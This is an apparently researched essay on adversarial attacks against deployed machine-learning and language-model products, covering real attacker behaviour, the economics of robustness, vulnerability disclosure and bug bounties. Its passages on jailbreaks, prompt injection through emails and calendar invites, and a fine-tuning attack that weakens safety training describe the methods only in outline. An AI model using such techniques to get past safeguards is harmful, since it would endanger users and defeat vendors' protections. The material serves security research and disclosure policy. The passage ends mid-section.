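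Researchers usually rate a model by the share of altered test inputs it still classifies correctly. In 2020, Evtimov and colleagues had raised a related doubt about what that rating meant for a deployed product. The test of sign recognition in 2023 and 2024 cars, where 28 of 30 combinations failed, supports their doubt.

Many papers didn't change products because they relied on unrealistic assumptions, but that doesn't explain why vendors didn't defend against the attacks that researchers had already carried out on a Tesla or an Amazon Echo.

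### What did real attackers do?

At a research seminar in July 2022, people from industry repeatedly told academics that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues, four of whom worked at companies, then examined that claim in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Many published attacks compute gradients, which show how much each small change to an input would change the model's output. The attacker can then pick the changes that do the most damage.

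After finding few relevant cases in the AI Incident Database, the researchers turned to the commercial phishing detector. It had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. The researchers picked 100 of these that seemed evasive. The detector had been uncertain about most of the rejected pages only because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

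The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. The most common was altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), followed by blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name. An attacker who can confuse a commercial detector with a blurred logo has no reason to use a gradient-based attack.

Facebook's four layers of spam defence show why a cleverer attack on one model may gain a spammer little. A single spam post earns almost nothing, so a spammer has to post a great deal, and the earlier layers detect that volume before the content classifiers come into play. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may, for example, get a lower posting limit. Facebook may respond by banning the user, removing the post, demanding proof that the user is human, or waiting. The same post can get different responses at different times,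 which makes it hard for an attacker to learn from them.

A company with several layers of defense can leave one of them weak without much risk. Miao (2023) tested the newer version of Google's phishing-page detector, which had two classifiers, and found that a published attack on the old version still worked against one of them. A phishing page has to get past both, so Google may have lost little by leaving the vulnerable one unchanged.

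Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that researchers do a poor job of measuring how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely.

| Place | Queries | Day of final submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

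Papers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, and the contest's winners used the fewest. But the winning team was two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished a month earlier. The fourth team had probably automated most of its work. We don't know how many hours each team worked, but a criminal who pays for people's time might well prefer the third- or fourth-placed method. In a similar contest for malware in 2020, the winners got every sample past every detector by hiding it inside another program.

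The research literature largely ignored such costs. Four leading security conferences published 1,549 papers from 2019 to 2021, of which 88 were on adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and those three counted expenses but not labour. Another 27% did not mention cost at all. Of the 88 papers, 63% tested attacks or defences on images, and only 5% tested them on malware, phishing or network intrusion.

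Apruzzese and colleagues stress that the individual papers were sound. They ask researchers to consider the whole system an attacker faces, estimate costs for both sides, and publish their code. They also ask companies to make collaboration easier.

### Is a robust model worth the money?

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) turned the cost argument into a formula. They write that making a model robust, or hard for an attacker to fool, can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

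Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, that a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, and that a robust version would lose *z* in accuracy. The formula favours the robust version, by assuming that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust one does as well on attacks as on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, robustness reduces the total cost of mistakes only when:

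*z* < *A* × *p*

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust version can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. It would have to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even if it cost nothing to build.

Attacks often cost more than ordinary mistakes, though. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary mistake, the limit becomes *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*). For a model with 95% accuracy, the largest acceptable loss, in percentage points, is:

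| Share of inputs that are attacks | Same cost as a mistake | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

The company also has to recover the cost of making the model robust. Suppose that cost is $1 million, each mistake costs $10 and, in the 1% example, the robust model loses half a point of accuracy. It would prevent a net 0.45 mistakes per 100 predictions, so the company would break even after about 22 million predictions.

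Raff and colleagues kept the same formula in the version they published in 2025. They advise most companies against building robust models. Other measures can be cheaper, such as using cryptographic signatures to protect training data from tampering. They make an exception for attacks that are both realistic and very costly, as in the loan example.

The advice depends on *p* and *k*, which companies can rarely know unless they monitor their models. The formula also compares only an ordinary model with a robust one, but a company can add a separate filter instead. Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks needed about 24% more computing power, far less than a hundredfold increase.

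Security companies reasoned similarly, but without the formula. In a July 2022 Twitter discussion reproduced by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why Sophos should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got through. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. The researcher Battista Biggio replied that the work was still useful because it made attacks more expensive and showed which designs were insecure. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both had a point, since Berlin was talking about mass attacks and the papers mostly deal with a careful attacker trying to stay unnoticed.

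### Would anyone have noticed an attack?

The claim that real attackers don't use these methods relies on nobody having seen them do it, which is weak evidence if few people look. None of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. The phishing study did look for attacks, but only among pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It would have missed a successful attack, which would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence.

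It is also hard to tell from a finished page how it was made. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients and that they can't yet prove otherwise. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still claims, citing earlier work by Apruzzese, that people attacking intrusion detectors don't compute gradients. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks take a lot of resources for little benefit.

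Attackers don't need gradients to exploit a model. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked Gmail's file-type model, note that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the ones that work best. Some criminals have already fooled deployed models. Mink and colleagues cite attackers who got past face recognition at the Chinese financial company Ant Group to impersonate its customers, and others who poisoned the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it flagged harmless files.

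Waiting for more such attacks is risky because defences take a long time to build. In 2001 the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server software. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months in 2002 to fix known flaws and then changed how its engineers wrote and checked code. Customers had to wait for new versions to get the full benefit. Reported flaws fell by 45% between Windows XP and its successor Vista, and by 91% between the 2000 and 2005 versions of Microsoft's database software. A carmaker may need even longer if the weakness is in a camera that owners can't replace.

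This argument is strongest for products that stay in use for years and whose failures have serious consequences. It is weaker for a spam filter, which the vendor can retrain as soon as a new trick appears. It also doesn't settle which defence a company should build, since researchers have broken so many of the published ones.

### What changed with language models?

The 2020 interviews and the phishing pages from July 2022 predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Grosse and colleagues ran their survey after that release but excluded people who only used tools like ChatGPT. The people Mink and colleagues interviewed mostly built forecasting and classification models.

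Language models have weakened the argument that attackers lack access more than any other. More than a third of the practitioners in the 2023 survey said their systems allowed no queries, but a public chatbot has to accept them from strangers. An assistant that reads email takes in text from anyone who knows the address, so an attacker doesn't need an account.

Attacks on the model itself have also become easy. "Real attackers guess" is still a fair description, but guessing now means typing a sentence in ordinary language, as in the calendar invitations that manipulated Gemini. Criminals choose the easiest route, which used to be a reason to neglect attacks on models but is now a reason to expect them against products like Gemini.

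The possible damage is greater too, because an assistant can send private files or operate a boiler, while a fooled classifier only gives a wrong answer. Both *p* and *k* in Raff and colleagues' formula have probably risen for these products. The formula still doesn't fit well, because it assumes a company can buy a model that resists attacks, and nobody sells one that reliably resists prompt injection.

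The older findings about organisations may have held up better. A company that adds a chatbot to its website still has to decide who will secure it. The flaw that Atlassian's assistant shared with Microsoft's Copilot suggests that developers still don't always hear about attacks on other products.

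## Does private notice to the vendor lead to fixes?

Private notice has led to fixes mainly where the vendor could change one specific feature, as with the leaks in language-model services. It has achieved much less for jailbreaks, and for cameras and microphones already on sale. Many researchers who published attacks never notified a vendor, often because they had attacked a model they trained themselves. In 2025, more than a third of AI vendors had no public way to receive a report. Nobody seems to have counted how many private reports end in a fix, so the evidence comes from individual cases and vendors' written policies.

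### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure comes from ordinary software security, where it usually has four steps:

1. The finder locates a contact at the vendor and sends a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw.
2. The two sides agree on a publication date, often 90 days away.
3. The vendor writes a patch and sends it to customers.
4. The vendor, the finder or both publish an advisory, which describes the flaw and tells customers how to protect themselves.

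The deadline gives the vendor time to write a patch and a reason not to delay, since the finder can publish after that date.

*The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) reduces disclosure to two questions that the finder keeps asking: what to do with the information, and who else to tell. The second gets difficult when a flaw affects many vendors or the vendor doesn't answer. A neutral coordinator can then take over, as the CERT Coordination Center has done since 1988.

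### Why models are harder to patch

A traditional software flaw usually comes from a programming mistake that can be corrected with a small change to the code. In *Securing AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) explain that a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so there is seldom a faulty line to correct, and retraining can be expensive. OpenAI once noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided that it wasn't serious enough to justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

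The available fixes can also make a model less accurate. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image classifiers harder to fool, in which the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. It needed extra training on more than a billion images, and the same kinds of altered picture still fooled it more than half the time. A defence against one attack may also help another. For example, training that stops an attacker from hiding a tank in a picture may make it easier to get the model to detect one that isn't there.

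Some systems also adapt to each user, such as phones that learn their owner's face. An attack may then work on one person's phone and fail on another's, so a vendor can't tell from the version number which customers are at risk.

It can also be hard to work out which vendor to notify. Many attacks transfer between models, so whoever finds one may have a dozen companies to notify, each with its own form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying them all could take a day or more. The company that sells a product also may not control the model inside it, because many applications run on a model from a larger developer.

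Models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download, are even harder to fix. The developer can release a better version but can't recall the copies that people already have. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point out that Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa are still heavily used years after their release. They advise researchers to notify the developer anyway, or to post a notice on the site that hosts the model.

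Lohn and Hoffman conclude that researchers should inform users as well as vendors, since users may have to protect themselves. They worry about policies like that of the British government, which doesn't disclose flaws in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design" because it thinks fixing one flaw in such software is pointless. If governments treated machine learning this way, users might never learn what risks they were taking.

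This advice suits a company that runs its own malware detector and can add a second check. It suits chatbots less well, because the vendor runs the model and customers can't alter it. Lohn and Hoffman also thought publishing working attack code was fairly safe, because attacks on models were unreliable outside the laboratory. That view was reasonable in 2022, but it is hard to apply to a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat window.

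### Who gave notice?

In early research there was often no vendor to notify. Tramèr and colleagues notified the designers of the thirteen defences they broke in 2020, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

Security specialists were meanwhile asking whether their own procedures could work for models. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a set of 2021 slides from the Software Engineering Institute, the CERT Coordination Center's parent body, considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. A Stanford working paper, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, said that too many organisations were "oblivious" to the weaknesses of the systems they were adopting, and argued that applying the usual disclosure policies would make them more aware.

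Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024, and found none that reported notifying a vendor. Just over half of the papers didn't discuss ethics.

That result makes researchers look more careless than they were. Many of the papers attacked models the researchers had trained themselves, or old public ones such as BERT. Lent and colleagues recorded "no" whenever a paper didn't mention disclosure, even if there was nobody to notify. They also searched for terms such as "backdoor" and "inversion", which would miss many papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection. But the papers that attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, didn't mention disclosure either, even though there was a vendor to notify.

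*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) shows how much the counting rule matters. It covers 54 papers on a related subject, language-model agents that hack. One paper reported coordinated disclosure, and the study marked disclosure as "not applicable" for the other 53. Lent and colleagues' rule would have counted those 53 as failures to disclose.

Computer security researchers have a stronger tradition of notifying vendors. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) found 257 papers that mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities, some in a dedicated section. Several recent papers on commercial language models follow this custom, including those on last-layer extraction, memorised books and hidden reasoning.

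Some researchers still choose not to notify vendors. For *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 automated conversations with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and four of the conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley notified no vendor because the tricks, such as presenting a request as academic research, were already well known. That is a fair reason not to delay publication. But Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the exact prompts from the public in case they helped attackers, and prompts that might help attackers would probably also have helped the vendors with testing.

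### What vendors say they will accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* gives the most complete account of vendors' policies on reporting flaws. Of the 264 AI vendors in the study, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a flaw. Another 21 offered only a contact address. The rest had a written policy, with or without payment for reports.

Developers of large models were more likely than other vendors to have a reporting channel. Only 8% of them lacked one, compared with 68% of companies selling data-science and machine-learning platforms. The difference may partly reflect how easily outsiders can access the products.

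Having a channel doesn't mean that a vendor wants reports about its models. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies at all, and some did so to exclude them. The earliest mention that the study found was from December 2018, when Tripadvisor ruled its AI product out of scope. The policies treated different kinds of flaw very differently:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
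|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept reports of flaws that expose data or the model itself, and they have also been best at fixing those flaws. Google excluded jailbreaks, saying that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. OpenAI said that flaws in a model's behaviour "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". So the policies probably reflect what vendors think they can fix, and a broader policy alone wouldn't produce more fixes.

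The policies lagged years behind the research on model extraction. The first academic paper on it appeared in 2016, but no vendor in the study explicitly accepted reports of it until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Vendors may have been less slow than this lag suggests, because a general policy can cover flaws it doesn't name. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor patched a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI flaws.

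Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% included a commitment such as replying within a stated time, compared with 31% of the others. The study didn't test whether vendors kept these commitments. It calls for research on how a policy's design affects the number of flaws vendors fix.

### What came back

Vendors' responses in published cases vary widely, even within the same company. Boucher and colleagues told several vendors that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language models. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the researchers received little response, and most of the vendors made no fix at the time.

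*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a flaw that Rivasseau reported to three developers in spring 2026. OpenAI replied within days. Google did not reply to two reports sent through Gemini's built-in reporting tool. Anthropic gave no meaningful feedback until Rivasseau wrote to individual researchers there, one of whom answered.

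The choice of channel may explain some of this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tried Gemini's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. The form also has no place to explain how a jailbreak works. A report sent this way may never reach anyone who could act on it, so Google's silence doesn't show that its security staff read and dismissed it.

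xAI did have an address for reports about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. xAI had not acknowledged the report on memorised books a month earlier either.

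Personal contacts help, but they don't guarantee a fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that developers listen to them but dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable and don't promise to act. Outsiders can't easily get a hearing, because reaching the right team often requires knowing someone on it. Both work for organisations that study AI safety, so they have an interest in developers taking such reports more seriously, but their account of xAI's silence fits what other researchers experienced.

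Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying to reports. If a company acknowledges a dangerous flaw and someone later uses it to cause harm, the acknowledgement could help the victims prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no example of a developer that ignored a report for this reason, and a developer with too few staff to handle reports would also fail to reply.

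### Should researchers wait or publish?

The main argument for withholding a working attack until there is a fix is that criminals could use it. But vendors may do nothing until the public finds out. Cylance, which had no advance notice, began patching within three days, while none of the companies told privately about the Dirty Road attack announced a fix.

Cylance's flaw was much easier to fix, so those two cases don't prove that publicity works better. Private notice with a deadline also worked for the last-layer extraction attack on OpenAI and Google. A deadline works well when the vendor can build a fix before it. Lent and colleagues recommend giving notice 60 to 90 days before publication and describing the disclosure in the paper.

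The value of a deadline is less clear when no fix exists. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. If so, the flaw will remain after 90 days, and waiting to publish only keeps users uninformed for longer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Each position may be right for some jailbreaks, since developers can block particular techniques but haven't stopped new ones from appearing.

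Some companies have replaced the deadline with permanent secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes for reporting jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed, unless it consents to publication. Such agreements may prevent a researcher from telling another developer whose model has the same flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that the prompts and the dangerous answers should stay secret, but they want researchers to be free to describe a finding in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, and to tell governments and other affected developers.

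Anthropic has already accepted most of this for a different kind of jailbreak. In 2026 the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak that made it help with hacking. Anthropic then opened a channel for reporting such jailbreaks without a secrecy agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other vendors and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing supports their explanation, although instructions for making a weapon are also harder to publish safely than a method that a software update can block.

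Researchers also disagree about whether to release the code for an attack. Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36% of the papers they examined. They argue that criminals will take the time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are too busy to. This argument for releasing code is strongest for attacks on public models, because other people can use the code to test their own systems and there may be no single vendor who could patch all those systems.

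### Legal risk and safe harbours

Testing a product for flaws often breaks its terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the rules at seven AI companies and drew on their experience as researchers. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator copied existing works. Losing an account can also end other projects, so some researchers avoid the most sensitive subjects or share their results only with friends.

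Lawsuits are a second risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without permission. Companies have used it against security researchers, but it is uncertain how it applies to someone who merely types an unusual prompt. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers people who bypass technical measures that protect copyrighted works. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it should not prosecute security research done in good faith. That policy concerns criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing.

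Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Those rules would typically require researchers to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To provide it, a company could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

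The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. But the legal proposal bases protection on what a person did, which a court could check afterwards. Somebody who used a jailbreak to commit fraud would have broken the rules and lost the protection. The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because the company has to decide whether to restore an account before it knows what the user will do next. A company also can't protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images.

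Before the proposal was published, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found the wording ambiguous. At that time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so researchers had little protection they could rely on.

Safe harbours have since become common in vendor policies that mention AI. By 2025, about two-thirds of these policies included one, compared with 18% of the others. But many of the same policies exclude jailbreaks, so someone who reports a jailbreak may not be protected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described this uncertainty in August 2026.

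### One report for many vendors

A safe harbour protects the person who reports a flaw but doesn't get the report to everyone who needs it. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a disclosure process that would cover harmful behaviour as well as security flaws. An independent panel would settle disputes, so a vendor could not decide on its own that a flaw was a feature, as Mobileye did with projected road signs.

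In 2025 Longpre and colleagues published a broader plan, which grew out of a workshop held the year before. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at AI companies, and shared infrastructure for passing reports on. The infrastructure would include a Disclosure Coordination Center, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes as a kind of public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. The center would address the problem of transfer, because one report could alert every developer whose model might have the same weakness.

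The standard form now exists as FLARE-AI, a free online tool that Zhu and colleagues developed with 49 experts from 32 organisations and released on 1 July 2026. They had first compared 12 existing reporting systems, which required different information and classified harms in incompatible ways. According to the accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI*, organisations rarely shared the reports they received.

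The tool asks a few questions to work out what kind of flaw the user has found, then shows only the relevant parts of the form. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can use up to 30. The tool suggests which developers, government bodies and databases should receive the report and produces a file that their software can read. It directs anyone who has found images of child sexual abuse to the proper authorities instead, because possessing such material can be a crime.

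When FLARE-AI launched, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports through it. Users had to send reports to any other organisation themselves. Anthropic and Google had advised on the design, but that didn't commit either company to act on the reports it received.

FLARE-AI's most useful connection may be to the CERT Coordination Center. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's staff will review reports from FLARE-AI and, when they think it is justified, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also publish a warning, as they did about Cylance, so customers can learn about a flaw even if the vendor has no complete fix.

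## Do bug bounties reward attacks on machine learning?

Bug bounties reward attacks on machine learning, but mostly when the attack harms someone other than the attacker. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all pay for some attacks on their models, though Anthropic is the only one whose main programme for models is about jailbreaks. Google and Microsoft pay much less than their top rewards for attacks specific to models. Payment is also weak evidence that a company fixed the flaw. OpenAI paid one university team five weeks after hearing of a flaw, but there is no record of a fix.

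### How a bounty works

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its products. The company publishes a scope, which lists the products it wants people to test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. Staff try to reproduce each reported flaw, check that nobody reported it earlier, and rate its severity. If the report passes, they send it to the team that runs the product and pay the finder.

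A bounty program's scope affects which flaws get fixed because people who earn a living from bounties look for flaws that qualify for payment, and because an out-of-scope report may never reach an engineer. But companies fix some flaws they don't pay for. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers public thanks for unpaid reports that lead to a fix. It also excludes types of flaws for which Microsoft is already developing a broad fix, so an exclusion can be a sign that a repair is coming.

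Reports of flaws in language models are harder to check. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) explains that the same prompt can produce different answers. When Google's staff can't reproduce a flaw, they don't know whether the report is wrong or the flaw is rare. They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that appears once in a hundred attempts, but only five for one that appears half the time.

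OpenAI (2026) requires prompt injections reported to its safety programme to work at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves work but excludes some dangerous attacks, because an injection sent by email that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker sends it to enough people.

Jailbreaks raise another problem because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness, and Brown and Jaycox say it is hard to write rules for deciding when they do.

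### What the four companies pay for

OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. It excluded issues related to the content of prompts and responses, according to The Verge Today's *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*. In October 2023, Microsoft began paying for flaws in Bing's chatbot and accepted attacks on the model. Eligible flaws included making the chatbot reveal confidential information or bypassing its limit on session length, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. Miyashita (2023), announcing the programme for Microsoft, called it something to "learn and experiment with".

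Two weeks later, Google (2023) published a scope that followed the research literature closely but attached a condition to each kind of attack:

- Adversarial examples count if they reliably fool a security control. The attack on Gmail's file sorting would have met this condition, but a mislabelled holiday photo would not.
- Poisoning counts if the model's output then changes a victim's account or data.
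- Extracting training data counts if the data is sensitive and not public. Google also excluded copyright complaints, so getting a model to recite *Harry Potter* would earn nothing.
- Model extraction counts if the attacker recovers the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. It is unclear whether the last-layer attack would qualify, since it found the exact width but recovered the weights only up to a change of coordinates.

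The main rules now look like this:

| Company | Began paying for attacks on models | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2023 | changing a victim's account or data, leaking data, stealing model parameters | jailbreaks and other content problems | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | October 2023 | flaws that affect other users' security | prompt injection that affects only the attacker, leaked system prompts | $30,000 |
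| OpenAI (safety programme) | March 2026 | hijacked agents, leaked reasoning, harmful actions by agents | jailbreaks, except in private contests | $7,500 |
| Anthropic (model safety) | by August 2024, by invitation | universal jailbreaks | narrow jailbreaks | $25,000 in a 2025 contest |

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's 2025 rules put prompt injection out of scope. But the rules cover attacks that change a victim's data or leak it without approval, as most serious prompt injections do. In practice, Google pays for prompt injections that cause this damage.

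The top rewards are often for conventional flaws, so they can mislead about what attacks on machine learning earn. They also give a skilled hunter who wants money good reason to look for conventional flaws instead. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for a critical code injection flaw in Copilot, but at most $8,000 for a critical case of "inference manipulation", its category for attacks that manipulate a model's answers. Google pays up to $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. OpenAI's safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI has raised the maximum for critical flaws in its separate security programme to $100,000, according to GReverse's *OpenAI's New Safety Program* (2026).

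Scopes can also shrink. In September 2025 Microsoft removed "model manipulation", its category for attacks such as poisoning, from the Copilot award table.

OpenAI's safety programme covers misuse that doesn't meet the definition of a security flaw, such as an agent performing a forbidden action at scale on OpenAI's own website, or model output that reveals hidden reasoning. The rule on hidden reasoning was two months old when OpenAI turned down Matthew Green's report on encrypted reasoning.

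Anthropic, by contrast, was paying for jailbreaks by 2024, but it launched a public programme that pays for ordinary security flaws only on 7 May 2026, replacing an unpaid one, according to its notice on the bounty site HackerOne. The jailbreak programme pays for universal jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's support site. This reduces the problem Google has with duplicates, because a technique counts as one flaw however many questions it gets the model to answer.

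### How much they have paid

Google has published the most useful figures. In the first year of its bounty for generative AI products, it received more than 140 reports and paid over $50,000, or roughly $360 per report. Brown and Jaycox write that about one report in six led a product team to make a change, which suggests about 23 changes. Reports to Google's other bounties led to changes at a similar rate.

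Payments rose sharply in April 2025, when Google invited selected researchers to a hacking event in Tokyo. The event produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. In October 2025 Google said it had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws to date, so most of that money probably came from the Tokyo event. In all of 2025, Google paid over $890,000 for AI flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* (2026). That was about 5% of its bounty payments and less than a quarter of what it paid for flaws in Chrome.

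Microsoft's totals are larger, but they combine AI reports with all others. The company paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Its Zero Day Quest contest, which covers cloud services and Copilot, drew more than 600 reports and paid $1.6 million in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025). The 2026 contest paid $2.3 million.

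Microsoft ran a bounty from 17 February to 18 March 2026 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in which Aim Labs had found EchoLeak. Only the few people who took part in that year's live event could claim its rewards.

### Contests

In the summer of 2021 Twitter held an early contest to find flaws in a model's output. The model, a neural network, chose which part of a large picture to show in a preview, and users had complained in 2020 that it favoured white faces. Twitter published the model's code and offered $7,000 in prizes for evidence of bias.

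Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won the $3,500 first prize. Kulynych used an image generator to alter artificial faces step by step and recorded which changes made the model rate a face as more important. It gave higher ratings to faces that looked younger and slimmer, with lighter or warmer skin. Other prizewinners showed that the model tended to crop out people with white hair and favoured Latin over Arabic script.

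Twitter began showing full pictures in its phone apps in May 2021, before the contest opened, so the contest did not cause the main product change. That change followed users' complaints and Twitter's own study of the model, so users and Twitter's researchers deserve the credit if it counts as a redesign. The contest produced a clearer account of a component that Twitter was already phasing out.

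Anthropic has used contests to test a safeguard before release. It asked people to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of its classifiers, answer ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on this over two months. Nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic then built a less restrictive version.

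In May 2025 Anthropic ran another contest, with rewards of up to $25,000, which ended four days before Claude Opus 4 came out. It moved the participants to a new programme that tested the classifiers on that model (Anthropic, 2025). Outsiders could look for weaknesses before customers depended on the safeguard, but four days left little time to fix any found near the end of the contest.

OpenAI has held similar contests for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten questions answered with one prompt. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five questions. Only the first full success earns the main prize, so a university team could spend weeks on the problem without winning the money, and the secrecy agreement could keep the team from publishing a paper.

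### A fine-tuning flaw

One academic attack that went through OpenAI's bug bounty has unusually clear dates. *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on fine-tuning, a service in which a customer supplies example conversations and the vendor trains a private copy of its model on them. OpenAI screens the examples for harmful content, so the attacker needs harmless ones that still weaken the model's safety training.

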